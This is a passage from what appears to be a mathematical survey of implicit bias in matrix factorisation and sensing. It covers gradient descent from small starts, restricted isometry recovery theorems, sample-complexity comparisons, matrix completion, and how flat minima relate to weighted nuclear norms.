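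Independence also explains why disconnected data lead to a higher rank than necessary. For the matrix to have rank 1, all rows of U and V must be multiples of one vector. Fitting the data can align rows within a connected block, but not rows in different blocks. Bai and colleagues show this with a 3 by 3 matrix that has 1, 3, 3 and 9 in its corners, 5 in the centre and four missing entries. The outer product of (1, √5, 3) with itself is a rank-1 completion. Gradient descent instead fits the corners first, with rank 1, and then the centre. The rows that fit the centre grow in whatever direction they started, so the result has rank 2.

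Gradient descent also differs from greedy low-rank learning on this problem. It fills the missing entries with values that change from run to run, while greedy low-rank learning fills them with zeros. The theorem about later phases does not apply, because a matrix that fits only the corners is not a local minimum among rank-1 matrices.

Connected data also allow only one rank-1 completion, whatever algorithm is used. If M has rank 1, its entries are products u_i v_j. Given u_1, an observed nonzero entry in row 1 determines the corresponding v_j, which in turn determines other values of u, and so on through the graph. With disconnected data, one can double the values of u and halve those of v in one block, which changes the missing entries but none of the observed ones.

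Bai and colleagues reconstructed 100 random 10 by 10 matrices of rank 1 from 19 entries each. The errors were small for two connected patterns of observed entries and much larger for a disconnected one, where the entries did not determine the matrix and no method could have recovered it reliably.

### How far the low-rank description holds

For connected data, the evidence that gradient flow finds a solution of the lowest rank is mostly experimental. Bai and colleagues prove that it does if its path reaches the best possible fit at each rank in turn. They observed such a path in a 4 by 4 problem with one missing entry, but it is still an open question why connected data should ensure this.

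The initialisation may also have to be extremely small. For [1 2; 3 ?], random entries with a variance of about 10⁻⁷ were small enough to find the rank-1 value, 6. For [1 2; 20 ?], where the rank-1 value is 40, Bai and colleagues had to reduce the variance to about 10⁻⁸³ before the second singular value vanished. They expect that with 100 in place of 20, machine precision would make the rank-1 solution nearly impossible to reach. The observed entries are connected in all three problems, so connectivity alone is not enough to predict which solution gradient descent will find from a practical initialisation.

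With general linear measurements, gradient flow can fail to minimise rank even in the limit. In the diagonal example from Arora and colleagues, the flow ends at a rank-2 solution with the smallest possible trace, although a rank-1 solution exists. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Pesme and Flammarion that the greedy low-rank description does not extend to diagonal linear networks. Some failures are to be expected because minimising rank is NP-hard, so it would be very surprising if a local search always succeeded quickly.

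The smallest nuclear norm still predicts gradient descent's solution well in many problems. On the MovieLens ratings, factored gradient descent reached a nuclear norm within 6% of the minimum. One reason is that low rank and small nuclear norm often favour the same solution. Take a random 2 by 2 matrix of rank 1 with one entry missing, and let the entries of its two factors be independent draws from the same distribution. At least half the time, the missing entry is no larger in absolute value than the diagonally opposite one, and nuclear-norm minimisation then recovers it. The 150,000 small problems that Gunasekar and colleagues generated were also unlikely to reveal a large disagreement, because they involved 3 by 3 positive semidefinite matrices, which are too small to contain the counterexample of Li and colleagues.

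Finding the lowest-rank completion is useful only if the true matrix has low rank. With R = 100, the rank-1 completion puts 10,000 in the missing position even if the true entry is 1. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, argues more generally that a model generalises when the kind of simplicity its training favours matches the data. As evidence that real data can match a preference for low rank, Razin reports that predictors of extremely low rank, in a sense defined for tensors, can fit standard image-recognition data sets.

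## Recovery by gradient descent from a small start under restricted isometry

Landscape guarantees require restricted isometry at order r + r*, so they fail once the factors are wide enough to fit the data in many ways. Gradient descent from a small start can still find M. This is proved in several theorems for any search rank up to full width, assuming restricted isometry only at an order set by the true rank r*. The proofs follow the path of gradient descent instead of examining every point where it could stop.

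### Why the true rank sets the order

In the symmetric case, X = UU^T, and the measurements are scaled so that A preserves squared lengths on average. Each step multiplies U by I − ηG, where G = Σ_i ⟨A_i, X − M⟩ A_i. If we observed every entry, G would equal X − M. With fewer measurements, G differs from X − M by an error matrix E. As long as E is small, gradient descent behaves almost as it does in the fully observed problem.

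To bound E, let Z = X − M and let v be any unit vector. Then

v^T E v = ⟨A(Z), A(vv^T)⟩ − ⟨Z, vv^T⟩.

Suppose X has rank at most r*. Then Z has rank at most 2r*, and adding a multiple of vv^T raises this to at most 2r* + 1. Any inner product is a quarter of the difference between two squared lengths, that of the sum and that of the difference. Restricted isometry therefore bounds the right-hand side by δ_{2r*+1}‖Z‖_F. This holds for every v, so

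‖E‖_op ≤ δ_{2r*+1} ‖Z‖_F ≤ δ_{2r*+1} √(2r*) ‖Z‖_op.

The bound depends on the rank of the matrices that gradient descent visits, not on the number of columns in U. G is accurate if δ_{2r*+1} is well below 1/√r*.

From a full-width start, X never has rank exactly r*, because up to d − r* other eigenvalues remain, initially of order α². Splitting this remainder into rank-1 pieces shows that it adds at most δ_2 times its nuclear norm to E, a negligible amount when α is small. The proofs then show by induction that while X is close to low rank, G is accurate enough to keep it so in the next step.

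Recovery depends on running gradient descent on the factors rather than directly on X. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) reports an experiment with 10,000 Gaussian measurements of a 200 by 200 matrix M that has five eigenvalues equal to 1. Random-matrix theory predicts that B = Σ_i b_i A_i then has five eigenvalues near 1.05 and 195 unwanted ones between about −0.45 and 0.45. Gradient descent on X from zero moves along B at first, so the largest unwanted eigenvalues immediately reach 43% of the wanted ones. On the factors, each direction grows exponentially at its own rate. By the time the wanted part of U has grown a thousandfold, the fastest unwanted direction has grown only about 19-fold.

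### The first theorem, for full-size factors

Li, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved the first theorem of this kind. They scale M so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and start U at α times a d by d orthogonal matrix. Let q be the condition number of M, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest nonzero one. If

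δ_{4r*} ≤ c / (q³ √r* log² d)

for a small constant c, and α and η are small enough, then the squared Frobenius error is at most of order α√d/q² at every iteration between about

(q/η) log(d/α) and 1/(η√(dqα)).

For d = 100, q = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, this window runs from about 28/η to 10,000/η iterations, ignoring constants. As α shrinks, the beginning of the window grows only logarithmically in 1/α while the end grows as a power of 1/α, so the stopping time need not be precise.

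A Gaussian map has δ_k ≤ δ once m is of order kd/δ². Since δ must be of order 1/√r*, the theorem requires about dr*² measurements, up to logarithms and powers of q. Li, Ma and Zhang suspect that a constant δ would be enough. Their proof also covers stochastic gradient descent if each batch of measurements satisfies restricted isometry by itself.

Li, Ma and Zhang point out that commuting measurements keep the path on a fixed surface, but random ones do not seem to. They instead prove that the path stays among matrices of approximate rank at most r*, a set that depends on the observed values and not on the A_i.

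Li, Ma and Zhang apply the same idea to a neural network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. If the hidden units have weight vectors u_j, the output for an input x is Σ_j (u_j^T x)² = ⟨xx^T, UU^T⟩, so each training example is a rank-one measurement of UU^T. Such measurements violate restricted isometry, but their modified algorithm provably recovers the true matrix from about d r*⁵ q⁶ examples.

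### Any search rank, in three phases

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi extended the result to every search rank r ≥ r* and to random Gaussian starts. In terms of the condition number of M, they require

δ_{2r*+1} ≤ c / (q² √r*)

and a step size of at most c/(q²σ_1), where σ_1 ≥ … ≥ σ_{r*} are the nonzero eigenvalues of M. After a number of iterations proportional to log(1/α), the Frobenius error is at most a constant times α^{21/16}, where the constant depends on M and the dimensions. Starting ten times smaller therefore improves the bound about 20-fold and costs only a fixed number of extra iterations.

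The proof splits U into a signal and a remainder. Let the columns of P be the r* eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues. The matrix P^T U has r* rows, which span a subspace of R^r of dimension at most r*. The signal is U with each row projected onto this subspace, so it has rank at most r*. The remainder has rank at most r − r*, and its columns are perpendicular to those of M. The proof aims to show that the signal times its transpose converges to M while the remainder stays small.

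**Alignment.** While U is tiny, U_t ≈ (I + ηB)^t U_0, which is the power iteration described earlier. Restricted isometry puts B close to M, so the top r* eigenvectors of B nearly span the column space of M. Many algorithms compute these eigenvectors explicitly and start from them, which is called a spectral start. Gradient descent from a small random start finds nearly the same subspace in its first iterations.

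**Escape from saddles.** Matrices of rank below r*, including zero, can be saddles of the loss. Let s be the smallest singular value of P^T U. Each step multiplies s by at least 1 + η(σ_{r*}/4 − s²), so s grows exponentially until it is comparable to √σ_{r*}, and the path leaves the region of lower-rank saddles. The remainder grows by a factor of at most

1 + η(9aσ_1 + 2‖E‖_op),

where a measures the angle between the column space of the signal and that of M. For the remainder to grow more slowly than the signal, both terms in the brackets must be small compared with σ_{r*}.

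This also explains the condition on δ. Each step multiplies the angle a by 1 − ησ_{r*}/4 but adds an error of order η‖E‖_op, so the angle settles at about ‖E‖_op/σ_{r*}. By the earlier bound, this limit is of order δ√r* q. Keeping aσ_1 below σ_{r*} requires a < 1/q, and therefore δ < 1/(q²√r*).

**Local convergence.** Once the signal is large enough, its error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is comparable to the error contributed by the remainder. That contribution would be of order α² if the remainder did not grow. The exponent 21/16 allows for some growth.

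Up to a constant, the total number of iterations is 1/(ησ_{r*}) times the sum of the three terms below. The numbers are for the experiment with d = 200, r* = 5 and α = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷.

| Phase | Term | r = 10 | r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | ln(2q√(d/r)) | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Escape from saddles | ln(√σ_{r*}/α) | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Local convergence | ln(√σ_1/α) | 14.8 | 14.8 |

(The logarithm in the last term also contains a factor that equals 1 here.) Extra columns speed up the alignment, because the columns of a wider random start lie at a smaller angle to the eigenvectors of B. Extra columns hardly affect the other two phases. In a similar experiment with α = 0.001, raising r from 5 to 10 reduced the number of iterations, and raising it further made little difference.

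Because of alignment, the theorem also requires an extremely small start when the matrix is badly conditioned. The direction belonging to σ_{r*} must align before the one belonging to σ_1 reaches full size, and the σ_1 direction grows q times as fast. At full width, α must be below roughly (2q)^{−6q}, apart from milder factors. This bound is about 0.016 for q = 1 and 10⁻⁷⁸ for q = 10. If U starts at α times an orthogonal matrix instead, its columns already span the whole space, so no alignment is needed. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi then need α to be only of order √σ_{r*}/(qd).

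When r = r*, restricted isometry already rules out false minima, but the theorem adds a bound on the running time. The absence of false minima does not give such a bound, since gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past saddles. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi show that gradient descent from a small random start reaches the neighbourhood of M in polynomial time, and known local results then give convergence to M.

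The experiments succeed under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. With 10,000 measurements of a 200 by 200 symmetric matrix, the earlier calculation for Gaussian maps shows that δ_11 is at least about 0.57 under any scaling. The theorem requires it to be at most a small constant divided by √5.

### The rank-by-rank path under measurements

These theorems show that gradient descent reaches M but do not describe the intermediate stops. In their analysis of greedy low-rank learning, Li, Luo and Lyu proved that the path begins with a rank-1 phase, but they had to assume that it comes close to each later stop. Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, proved that it does when the measurements satisfy restricted isometry.

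Let Z_s be the positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most s with the smallest loss. In general it differs slightly from the best rank-s approximation of M, because the loss depends on M only through its measurements. Under their conditions, Z_s is unique for every s up to r*. As α shrinks, gradient descent comes arbitrarily close to Z_1, Z_2 and so on in order. The (s + 1)-th singular value of the iterate stays close to zero until the iterate has come close to Z_s. If the search rank r is at most r*, gradient descent converges to Z_r.

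The proof repeats the three phases for each s, using the top s eigenvectors of M instead of all r*. This brings X to within a fixed distance of Z_s. To get arbitrarily close, Jin and colleagues compare the path with gradient descent on a factor with only s columns, which converges to Z_s at a constant rate when started nearby. The two paths stay close for a time that grows without limit as α shrinks, which gives the comparison path enough time to converge.

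The eigenvalues of M must all be different. Let g be the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest gap between neighbours, counting zero as the last eigenvalue. The theorem requires

δ_{2r*+1} ≤ 10⁻¹² g^{−4.5} / r*.

A Gaussian map would need more than 10²⁴ measurements to satisfy this condition, whatever the size of the matrix, so the result concerns the limit and gives no usable threshold.

The steps are easy to see in experiments. With d = 50, r* = 5, full-size factors and 1,000 measurements, Jin and colleagues found that runs from α = 0.001 spent a long time near the best rank-1 approximation of M, then near the best rank-2 approximation, and so on. Runs from large starts did not pause this way. Increasing the number of measurements to 2,000 and 5,000 brought the path closer to these approximations. But a symmetric 50 by 50 matrix has only 1,275 distinct entries, so in those two cases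 the data alone determined M, and no preference for low rank was needed.

Gradient descent also saves time by passing few saddles. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) presents a saddle-escaping method that takes on the order of log⁴(1/ε) iterations to reach accuracy ε, compared with log(1/ε) for gradient descent from a small random start. The method's worst-case analysis allows for up to log³(1/ε) saddles, whereas gradient descent passes at most r*.

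### After the guaranteed time

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's theorem bounds the error at one particular iteration, and Li, Ma and Zhang's bounds it within a window of iterations. Neither describes the limit of an infinitely long run from a fixed α, whereas the nuclear-norm conjecture is about such runs.

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi ran gradient descent numerically for 400,000 iterations with r = 180. From α = 0.001, the loss and the recovery error both fell fast at first and then much more slowly. The loss kept falling towards zero, but the recovery error did not. This can happen because 180 columns can represent many matrices that fit the data and are close to M but not equal to it. From α = 0.5, the loss fell to machine precision at a constant rate, while the recovery error barely changed. From such a large start, small changes to the factors are enough to fit the data.

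Noise makes the stopping time more important, since wide factors can eventually fit the noise too. Li, Ma and Zhang note that their analysis tolerates a small amount of Gaussian noise. For larger errors, replacing the squared loss with a sum of absolute errors can help. Shi and Ma cite a 2023 result by Ma and Fattahi that, under an isometry condition matched to this loss, subgradient descent from a small start can recover M even when the factors have too many columns, some measurements are grossly corrupted and some global minima fit the noise.

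### Two factors and their imbalance

Stacking U on top of V does not carry the symmetric theorem over to UV^T, because the stacked measurements violate restricted isometry.

The direct approach has to control the imbalance U^T U − V^T V. It is constant under gradient flow, but a step of size η changes it by

η² (V^T G^T G V − U^T G G^T U).

In the fully observed problem, the two terms cancel once balanced factors have lined up with the singular vectors of M. With incomplete measurements, G contains an error that affects the two sides differently, so the terms no longer cancel. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) shows the effect in simulations. The imbalance stayed at its tiny initial value under full observation, but with incomplete measurements it grew at first and then levelled off at a value that was still small, though orders of magnitude larger.

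They proved that if δ_{2r*+1} ≤ c/(q³√r*), gradient descent nevertheless recovers M without any penalty, starting from small Gaussian factors and at any search rank r ≥ r*. The error in operator norm is at most of order α^{3/5}. The proof has to show that the imbalance is much smaller still in the directions that do not belong to M. It also requires a step size that shrinks like 1/log(1/α), so the bound on the number of iterations grows like log²(1/α) instead of log(1/α). As in the symmetric theorem, the largest permitted α shrinks exponentially with q.

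An explicit penalty simplifies the problem. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues analysed gradient descent with the added term ⅛‖U^T U − V^T V‖_F². With this coefficient and infinitely many measurements, the loss is, up to a constant,

⅛ ‖WW^T − 2C‖_F², where C = [0 M; M^T 0]

and W is U stacked on V. This is a symmetric factorisation problem whose target, 2C, has eigenvalues ±2σ_i and zeros. The part of W along the positive eigenvectors grows to fit them. The part along the negative ones shrinks at a constant rate, since WW^T cannot represent them. Along the zero eigenvectors there is no linear force, and the leftover product shrinks only like 1/t.

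For a start already close to balanced factors of M, Chen and colleagues bound the operator-norm error after t steps by a constant times the larger of

1/(ηt + 1/σ_{r*}) and qσ√((d1 + d2)/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the A_i have entries of unit variance. The first term is the slow decay of the extra directions, and an explicit example shows that 1/t is the correct rate. The second is the error due to noise. In Frobenius norm this noise error can be √r times as large, so the bound worsens with extra columns. If r = r*, there are no surplus columns to slow the decay, and the convergence is exponential.

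Imbalance between the factors can prevent the slow decay. Consider one surplus column with a single entry u in U and v in V, whose product should be zero. Gradient flow gives du/dt = −uv² and dv/dt = −vu², and u² − v² stays constant. If u = v, the product decays like 1/(2t). If u² − v² = c > 0, then u² tends to c and v decays like exp(−ct). This fits a result by Xiong and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, that gradient descent without noise or a penalty converges exponentially at a rate that depends on the starting point. A balancing penalty drives c to zero, which restores the slow rate.

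### How many measurements are necessary

The path theorems require the number of Gaussian measurements to be proportional to r*², whereas nuclear-norm minimisation needs only order r*d measurements. Stöger and Zhu (2025), in *Non-convex matrix sensing*, traced the extra factor to the bound on the error matrix E.

For a fixed matrix Z of rank r* and operator norm 1, chosen without looking at the measurements, E has operator norm of order √(r*d/m). But the proofs apply restricted isometry, which must hold for all such Z at once, including those chosen to exploit the particular A_i. Stöger and Zhu show that for the worst Z the norm of E is at least (1/16)√(r*²d/m). To construct such a Z, fix a unit vector u and form the matrix

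H = (1/m) Σ_i ⟨A_i, uu^T⟩ A_i.

H behaves like a Gaussian matrix whose top singular values are all of order √(d/m). A matrix Z of rank r* perpendicular to u can align with r* of the corresponding singular directions, which makes u^T E u = ⟨H, Z⟩ of order r*√(d/m). In the experiment with d = 200 and m = 10,000 measurements, the error is about 0.45 for a fixed Z of rank 5. For the worst Z of rank 5 it is nearly 1, as large as the eigenvalues of M. Any bound that holds for all low-rank matrices must therefore include the factor r*.

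The iterates of gradient descent depend only weakly on any single component of the A_i, so the worst Z does not arise. For each unit vector w, Stöger and Zhu define a virtual run of gradient descent that does not depend on the components ⟨A_i, ww^T⟩. They show that the real run stays close to every virtual run, which gives nearly the same bound as for a fixed Z. When r = r*, M is positive semidefinite and the start is spectral, order r*dq² measurements are then enough for exponential convergence to M. With noise, the Frobenius error is of order qσ√(r*d/m), a factor q above the best possible.

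The table compares these requirements, leaving out constants and logarithms, with d as the larger dimension.

| Method and start | Search rank | Gaussian measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm minimisation | Not applicable | r*d |
| UU^T, spectral start | r* | r*d q² |
| UU^T, small random start | Any r ≥ r* | r*²d q⁴ |
| UV^T, small random start | Any r ≥ r* | r*²d q⁶ |
| UU^T, rank-by-rank path | Any | r*³d g⁹ |
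| UV^T with penalty, start near M | Any r ≥ r* | r²d q² |

When r* exceeds √d, r*²d is larger than d², the number of entries in a square matrix, so the theorems for small random starts no longer cover any case with fewer measurements than entries. The result with a balancing penalty has the same limitation, with the search rank r in place of r*, so it does not cover full-width factors in that case either.

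Two papers from 2026 extended the linear dependence on r* to other algorithms. Li and Huang (2026), in *Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity*, proved it for general products UV^T. Their method multiplies the gradient for U by (V^T V)^{-1} and the gradient for V by (U^T U)^{-1}, which makes the convergence rate independent of q. In November, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Optimal Sample Complexity of Riemannian Gauss-Newton for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*, proved it for a method that solves a least-squares problem on the tangent space, then truncates the result to rank r*. After t iterations, the error bound is proportional to 2^{−2^t}, a factor of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ when t = 6.

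Both results use a spectral start and factors or matrices of exactly the true rank. Li and Huang list small random starts and overparameterisation as open directions, and every method that Wu and colleagues compare uses a spectral start, so the gap for small random starts still appears to be open. At r = r* the open question is about speed, since order r*d measurements already rule out false minima and gradient descent from a random start eventually reaches M. At larger r the question is also which solution gradient descent finds.

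### Matrix completion

Matrix completion violates restricted isometry at every order, so a proof must show that the iterates stay incoherent, as M is. Ma and Fattahi (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion*, proved this for UU^T at any search rank, without a penalty. They compare gradient descent with auxiliary runs that each leave out the randomness of the observations in one row. They extended this comparison, which earlier proofs had used only near M, to the whole path from a small start.

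For an incoherent M with bounded condition number, the error is proportional to α if the number of observed entries is at least of order

d r*⁹ log²(d) log⁶(1/α).

Neither this number nor the final accuracy depends on the search rank. But the bound is very weak because it contains the factor r*⁹. For r* = 5, this factor is about two million, so the bound is below the total of d² entries only for matrices with many millions of rows. In experiments with d = 100 and r* = 3, gradient descent recovered M from far fewer entries than the theorem requires. More observations and smaller starts improved the accuracy of overparameterised runs but made no difference when r = r*.

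For two factors, *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (2025) proves exponential convergence without a penalty and shows that the imbalance stays small, but it assumes a spectral start. The best sample size that Wu and colleagues report for a factored or fixed-rank method is of order μ r*d log(d) log(2μ r*q), where μ is the coherence. This size is nearly linear in r* and depends only logarithmically on q. That result is for the tangent-space method with a specially designed start, so the best known guarantee for gradient descent from a small start still requires a sample size that grows as the ninth power of r*.

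## Flat minima, small norm and balanced factors

A third proposal is that training selects flat solutions, meaning ones around which the loss rises slowly. Interest in flatness comes from neural networks, where flat solutions often predict new data well, although *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) also cites studies in which sharper solutions did better. In matrix factorisation, one can work out exactly which product a preference for flatness selects and when that product is M.

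### Three properties of a factorisation

Ding and colleagues compare three properties that a pair (U, V) with zero loss can have:

- It is norm-minimal if no other pair that fits the data has a smaller ‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F².
- It is balanced if U^T U = V^T V.
- It is flat if no other pair that fits the data has a smaller scaled trace of the Hessian.

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each entry of U and V. The scaled trace divides U's part of this sum by d1 and V's part by d2, because the two factors have different numbers of rows. For a square d × d matrix, the scaled trace is the ordinary trace divided by d.

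At a pair with zero loss, the second derivative in a direction (D, F) is

‖A(DV^T + UF^T)‖²,

since the only other term multiplies the error, which is zero. Suppose first that we observe the whole matrix, so that A leaves every matrix unchanged. Changing the entry of U in row i and column j adds that amount of v_j^T to row i of the product, where v_j is the j-th column of V. The second derivative is therefore ‖v_j‖². Summing over the d1 rows and all columns gives d1‖V‖_F², and the entries of V contribute d2‖U‖_F² in the same way. After the scaling, the total is

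‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F².

The scaled trace is thus the same function that norm-minimal pairs minimise, so flat and norm-minimal pairs coincide. Every pair that fits now has the product M, and among factorisations of one fixed matrix the norm-minimal ones are exactly the balanced ones, as shown at the start. So all three properties coincide. ∎

With incomplete measurements, flatness, small norm and balance are not equivalent. Every matrix that fits the data has a balanced factorisation, so balance does not determine which matrix is selected. Flatness and small norm each select a matrix, but not always the same one.

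### The flattest product has the smallest weighted nuclear norm

For a general map A, the entries in column j of V determine the second derivatives with respect to column j of U. These add up to Σ_i ‖A_i v_j‖². Define two weight matrices,

D1 = ((1/d2) Σ_i A_i A_i^T)^{1/2} and D2 = ((1/d1) Σ_i A_i^T A_i)^{1/2}.

The scaled trace then equals

‖D1 U‖_F² + ‖D2 V‖_F².

This is the sum of the squared norms of the factors D1U and D2V, whose product is D1 X D2. If D1 and D2 are invertible, the formula for the nuclear norm as a cost of factors applies to this new pair. The smallest scaled trace among all factorisations of X is therefore 2‖D1 X D2‖_nuc, and the flat solutions are the factorisations that solve

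minimise ‖D1 X D2‖_nuc subject to A(X) = b and rank(X) ≤ r.

At full width the rank constraint has no effect, and the problem is convex. The ordinary trace would change how scale is divided between U and V, but not their product, because the minimum of that trace for each X is 2√(d1 d2) ‖D1 X D2‖_nuc.

In matrix completion, the weight matrix D1 is diagonal, and its i-th squared entry is the fraction of row i that we observe. The ordinary trace is the sum, over all observed positions (i, j), of the squared length of row i of U plus that of row j of V, so each row counts once for every observed entry it affects.

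In the running example, [1 2; 2 x] with x missing, the first row has two observed entries and the second row has one. The same is true of the columns, so D1 and D2 are both diag(1, 1/√2), and

D1 X D2 = [1 √2; √2 x/2].

The earlier formula for 2 by 2 matrices gives its squared nuclear norm as 8 + (x/2 − 1)² when x is at most 4, and (x/2 + 1)² when x is larger. The minimum is at x = 2. Minimising the ordinary nuclear norm gives x = 1, and minimising the rank gives x = 4. The flattest solution has a larger missing entry than the norm-minimal one because the second rows of U and V count only once.

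If we replace each 2 with R, the rank-1 completion has x = R². The flattest solution is this completion when R < √2, but it still has x = 2 for every R ≥ √2. More generally, for a rank-1 matrix with one entry missing, the flattest solution recovers the matrix if the missing entry is at most twice as large as the diagonally opposite one. For nuclear-norm minimisation, the missing entry can be at most as large as the opposite one.

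### Why flat solutions recover the matrix exactly

Ding and colleagues prove that on the order of r*(d1 + d2) Gaussian measurements are enough for the factors of every flat solution to multiply to M with high probability, at any search rank r ≥ r*.

**Restricted isometry.** If there are enough measurements, and they are scaled to preserve squared lengths on average, A changes the length of every matrix of rank at most 5r* by at most a small fraction ε.

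The weights D1 and D2 are close to the identity. For any unit vector v, the squared length of D1v is the average of ‖A(ve_i^T)‖² over the d2 coordinate vectors e_i. Each matrix ve_i^T has rank 1 and length 1, so all eigenvalues of D1 lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The same holds for D2.

**A change of variables.** Write Y = D1 X D2. Flat solutions minimise ‖Y‖_nuc subject to B(Y) = b, where B(Y) = A(D1^{-1} Y D2^{-1}). The matrices Y and D1^{-1} Y D2^{-1} have the same rank and nearly the same length, so B also satisfies restricted isometry. The theorem of Recht and colleagues then shows that D1 M D2 is the only minimiser, and hence that X = M. ∎

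With the constants in this proof, ε has to be below about 0.019. The sharp threshold for nuclear-norm minimisation gives a milder condition. Let ω be the largest eigenvalue of D1 and D2 divided by the smallest. The change of variables multiplies the restricted condition number by at most ω⁴, so it is enough that

κ_{2r*} ω⁴ < 5.83.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and 55,700 Gaussian measurements, ω⁴ is only about 1.03. So for large Gaussian maps, preferring flat solutions requires hardly more measurements than preferring a small nuclear norm.

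Minimising the two functions gives exactly the same matrix because both have a corner at M. Suppose that the top left entry t of [t 2; 2 4] is missing, where the rank-1 value is t = 1. As t increases, the squared nuclear norm falls at a rate of 6 just below t = 1 and rises at a rate of 10 just above it. The weights change these rates to 3.5 and 4.5, but the minimum stays at t = 1. If the bottom right entry x is missing instead, the squared nuclear norm is a smooth parabola around its minimum, so changing the weights moves the minimum from x = 1 to x = 2.

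Flat and norm-minimal factors can differ even when their product is the same. A flat pair balances D1U against D2V rather than U against V. For the matrix [1 3; 2 6] with the 1 missing, the norm-minimal factors have squared norms of 7.07 each, while the flat ones have 7.26 and 6.88. In general, the sum of squared norms of a flat pair is at most ω² times the minimum, and the nuclear norm of U^T U − V^T V is at most 2(ω² − 1)‖M‖_nuc.

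Ding and colleagues extend the result to rank-one measurements a_i^T M b_i, using the condition on absolute values. The weights involve squares, so they have to be bounded separately. The paper also treats networks with one hidden layer of squared units, which correspond to matrices of the form U_1U_1^T − U_2U_2^T. Order d r* training examples are enough for the flat solutions to recover the true network, compared with about d r*⁵ q⁶ in the theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang, where q is the condition number of M. However, Li, Ma and Zhang give an algorithm that finds the matrix, while the result of Ding and colleagues only describes the flattest solutions.

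### A weaker guarantee for completion

For matrix completion, Ding and colleagues prove approximate recovery. Suppose that we observe each entry independently with probability p. To recover an incoherent M up to an error of γ‖M‖_nuc in nuclear norm, p must be at least of order

(1/γ) √(r* log(d1 + d2) / min(d1, d2)),

as well as meeting a condition close to the usual one for nuclear-norm minimisation. For a d by d matrix this means order d^{1.5} observed entries, ignoring logarithms and the rank, where nuclear-norm minimisation needs order d for exact recovery.

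The usual proof constructs a dual certificate from the random positions, but here the weights depend on the same positions. Ding and colleagues instead combine two bounds. The flat solution's nuclear norm is at most ω² times that of M, and the second bound limits how slowly the nuclear norm can grow away from M. Because ω² − 1 is of order √(log(d)/(pd)) and the growth bound adds a factor of √(r*/p), the error falls below γ only when p reaches the value given above.

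Their experiments suggest that this requirement is too strict. They used true matrices of rank 2, or rank 3 for the squared networks, and ran each combination of size and number of measurements ten times. They counted a run as a success if the error was below 10⁻⁶ for a matrix of Frobenius norm 1. Flat solutions succeeded almost as often as nuclear-norm minimisation in all four problems, including completion. In the successful runs, the flat factors were nearly, but not exactly, norm-minimal and balanced.

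### The trace and the largest eigenvalue disagree

The trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Another common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the steepest direction. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived it for every zero-loss solution of the fully observed problem, at any depth. For two factors and the loss used here, it is

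λ_max = ‖U‖_op² + ‖V‖_op².

To see this, note that the Frobenius norm of DV^T + UF^T is at most ‖V‖_op ‖D‖_F + ‖U‖_op ‖F‖_F. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its square is at most (‖U‖_op² + ‖V‖_op²)(‖D‖_F² + ‖F‖_F²). Choosing D and F along the top singular vectors of U and V gives equality.

Since ‖M‖_op ≤ ‖U‖_op ‖V‖_op, the largest eigenvalue is at least 2‖M‖_op. It equals this exactly when U and V both have the operator norm √‖M‖_op. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, found the same condition independently. Balanced factors always satisfy it, but so do many unbalanced ones, because it constrains only the largest singular value of each factor. Kamber and Parhi give an example with M = diag(11, 2, 1):

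U = diag(√11, 2/3, 1) and V = diag(√11, 3, 1).

Here λ_max is 22, the smallest possible value, while the scaled trace is 33.4, compared with a minimum of 28.

With missing entries, minimising the two measures can also give different products. In the running example, the same calculation applied to the first row alone gives λ_max ≥ ‖u_1‖² + ‖V‖_op², where u_1 is the first row of U. The first row of the product, (1, 2), has length √5, so ‖u_1‖ ‖V‖_op is at least √5 and λ_max is at least 2√5, about 4.47. Only the completion with x = −1 attains this bound. Its rows are perpendicular and both have length √5, so its two singular values are equal, and it is as far from rank 1 as a 2 by 2 matrix can be.

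| Factorisation | x | Half the sum of squared norms | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-minimal | 1 | 4 | 12 | 5.41 |
| Smallest trace | 2 | 4.24 | 11.31 | 5.66 |
| Smallest largest eigenvalue | −1 | 4.47 | 13.42 | 4.47 |
| Rank 1, balanced | 4 | 5 | 12 | 6.70 |

The recovery theorem for flat solutions depends on measuring flatness by the trace of the Hessian. A small largest eigenvalue of the Hessian limits the operator norm of the factors, which does not favour low rank.

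Josz argues that even the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can fail to identify the flattest minima, because it ignores higher derivatives. The function y² + x²y⁴ is zero whenever y = 0, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 at all those points. But the function grows more slowly around the origin than around the other minima, and gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges there. Josz instead defines flatness by the largest change in the loss within a small distance of a point. When a fully observed matrix M is factorised into two factors, the flattest solutions are again the pairs whose operator norms both equal √‖M‖_op. Josz also shows that a solution which is flattest among its neighbours is flattest overall, so a method that keeps reducing sharpness cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally flattest.

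### More than two factors

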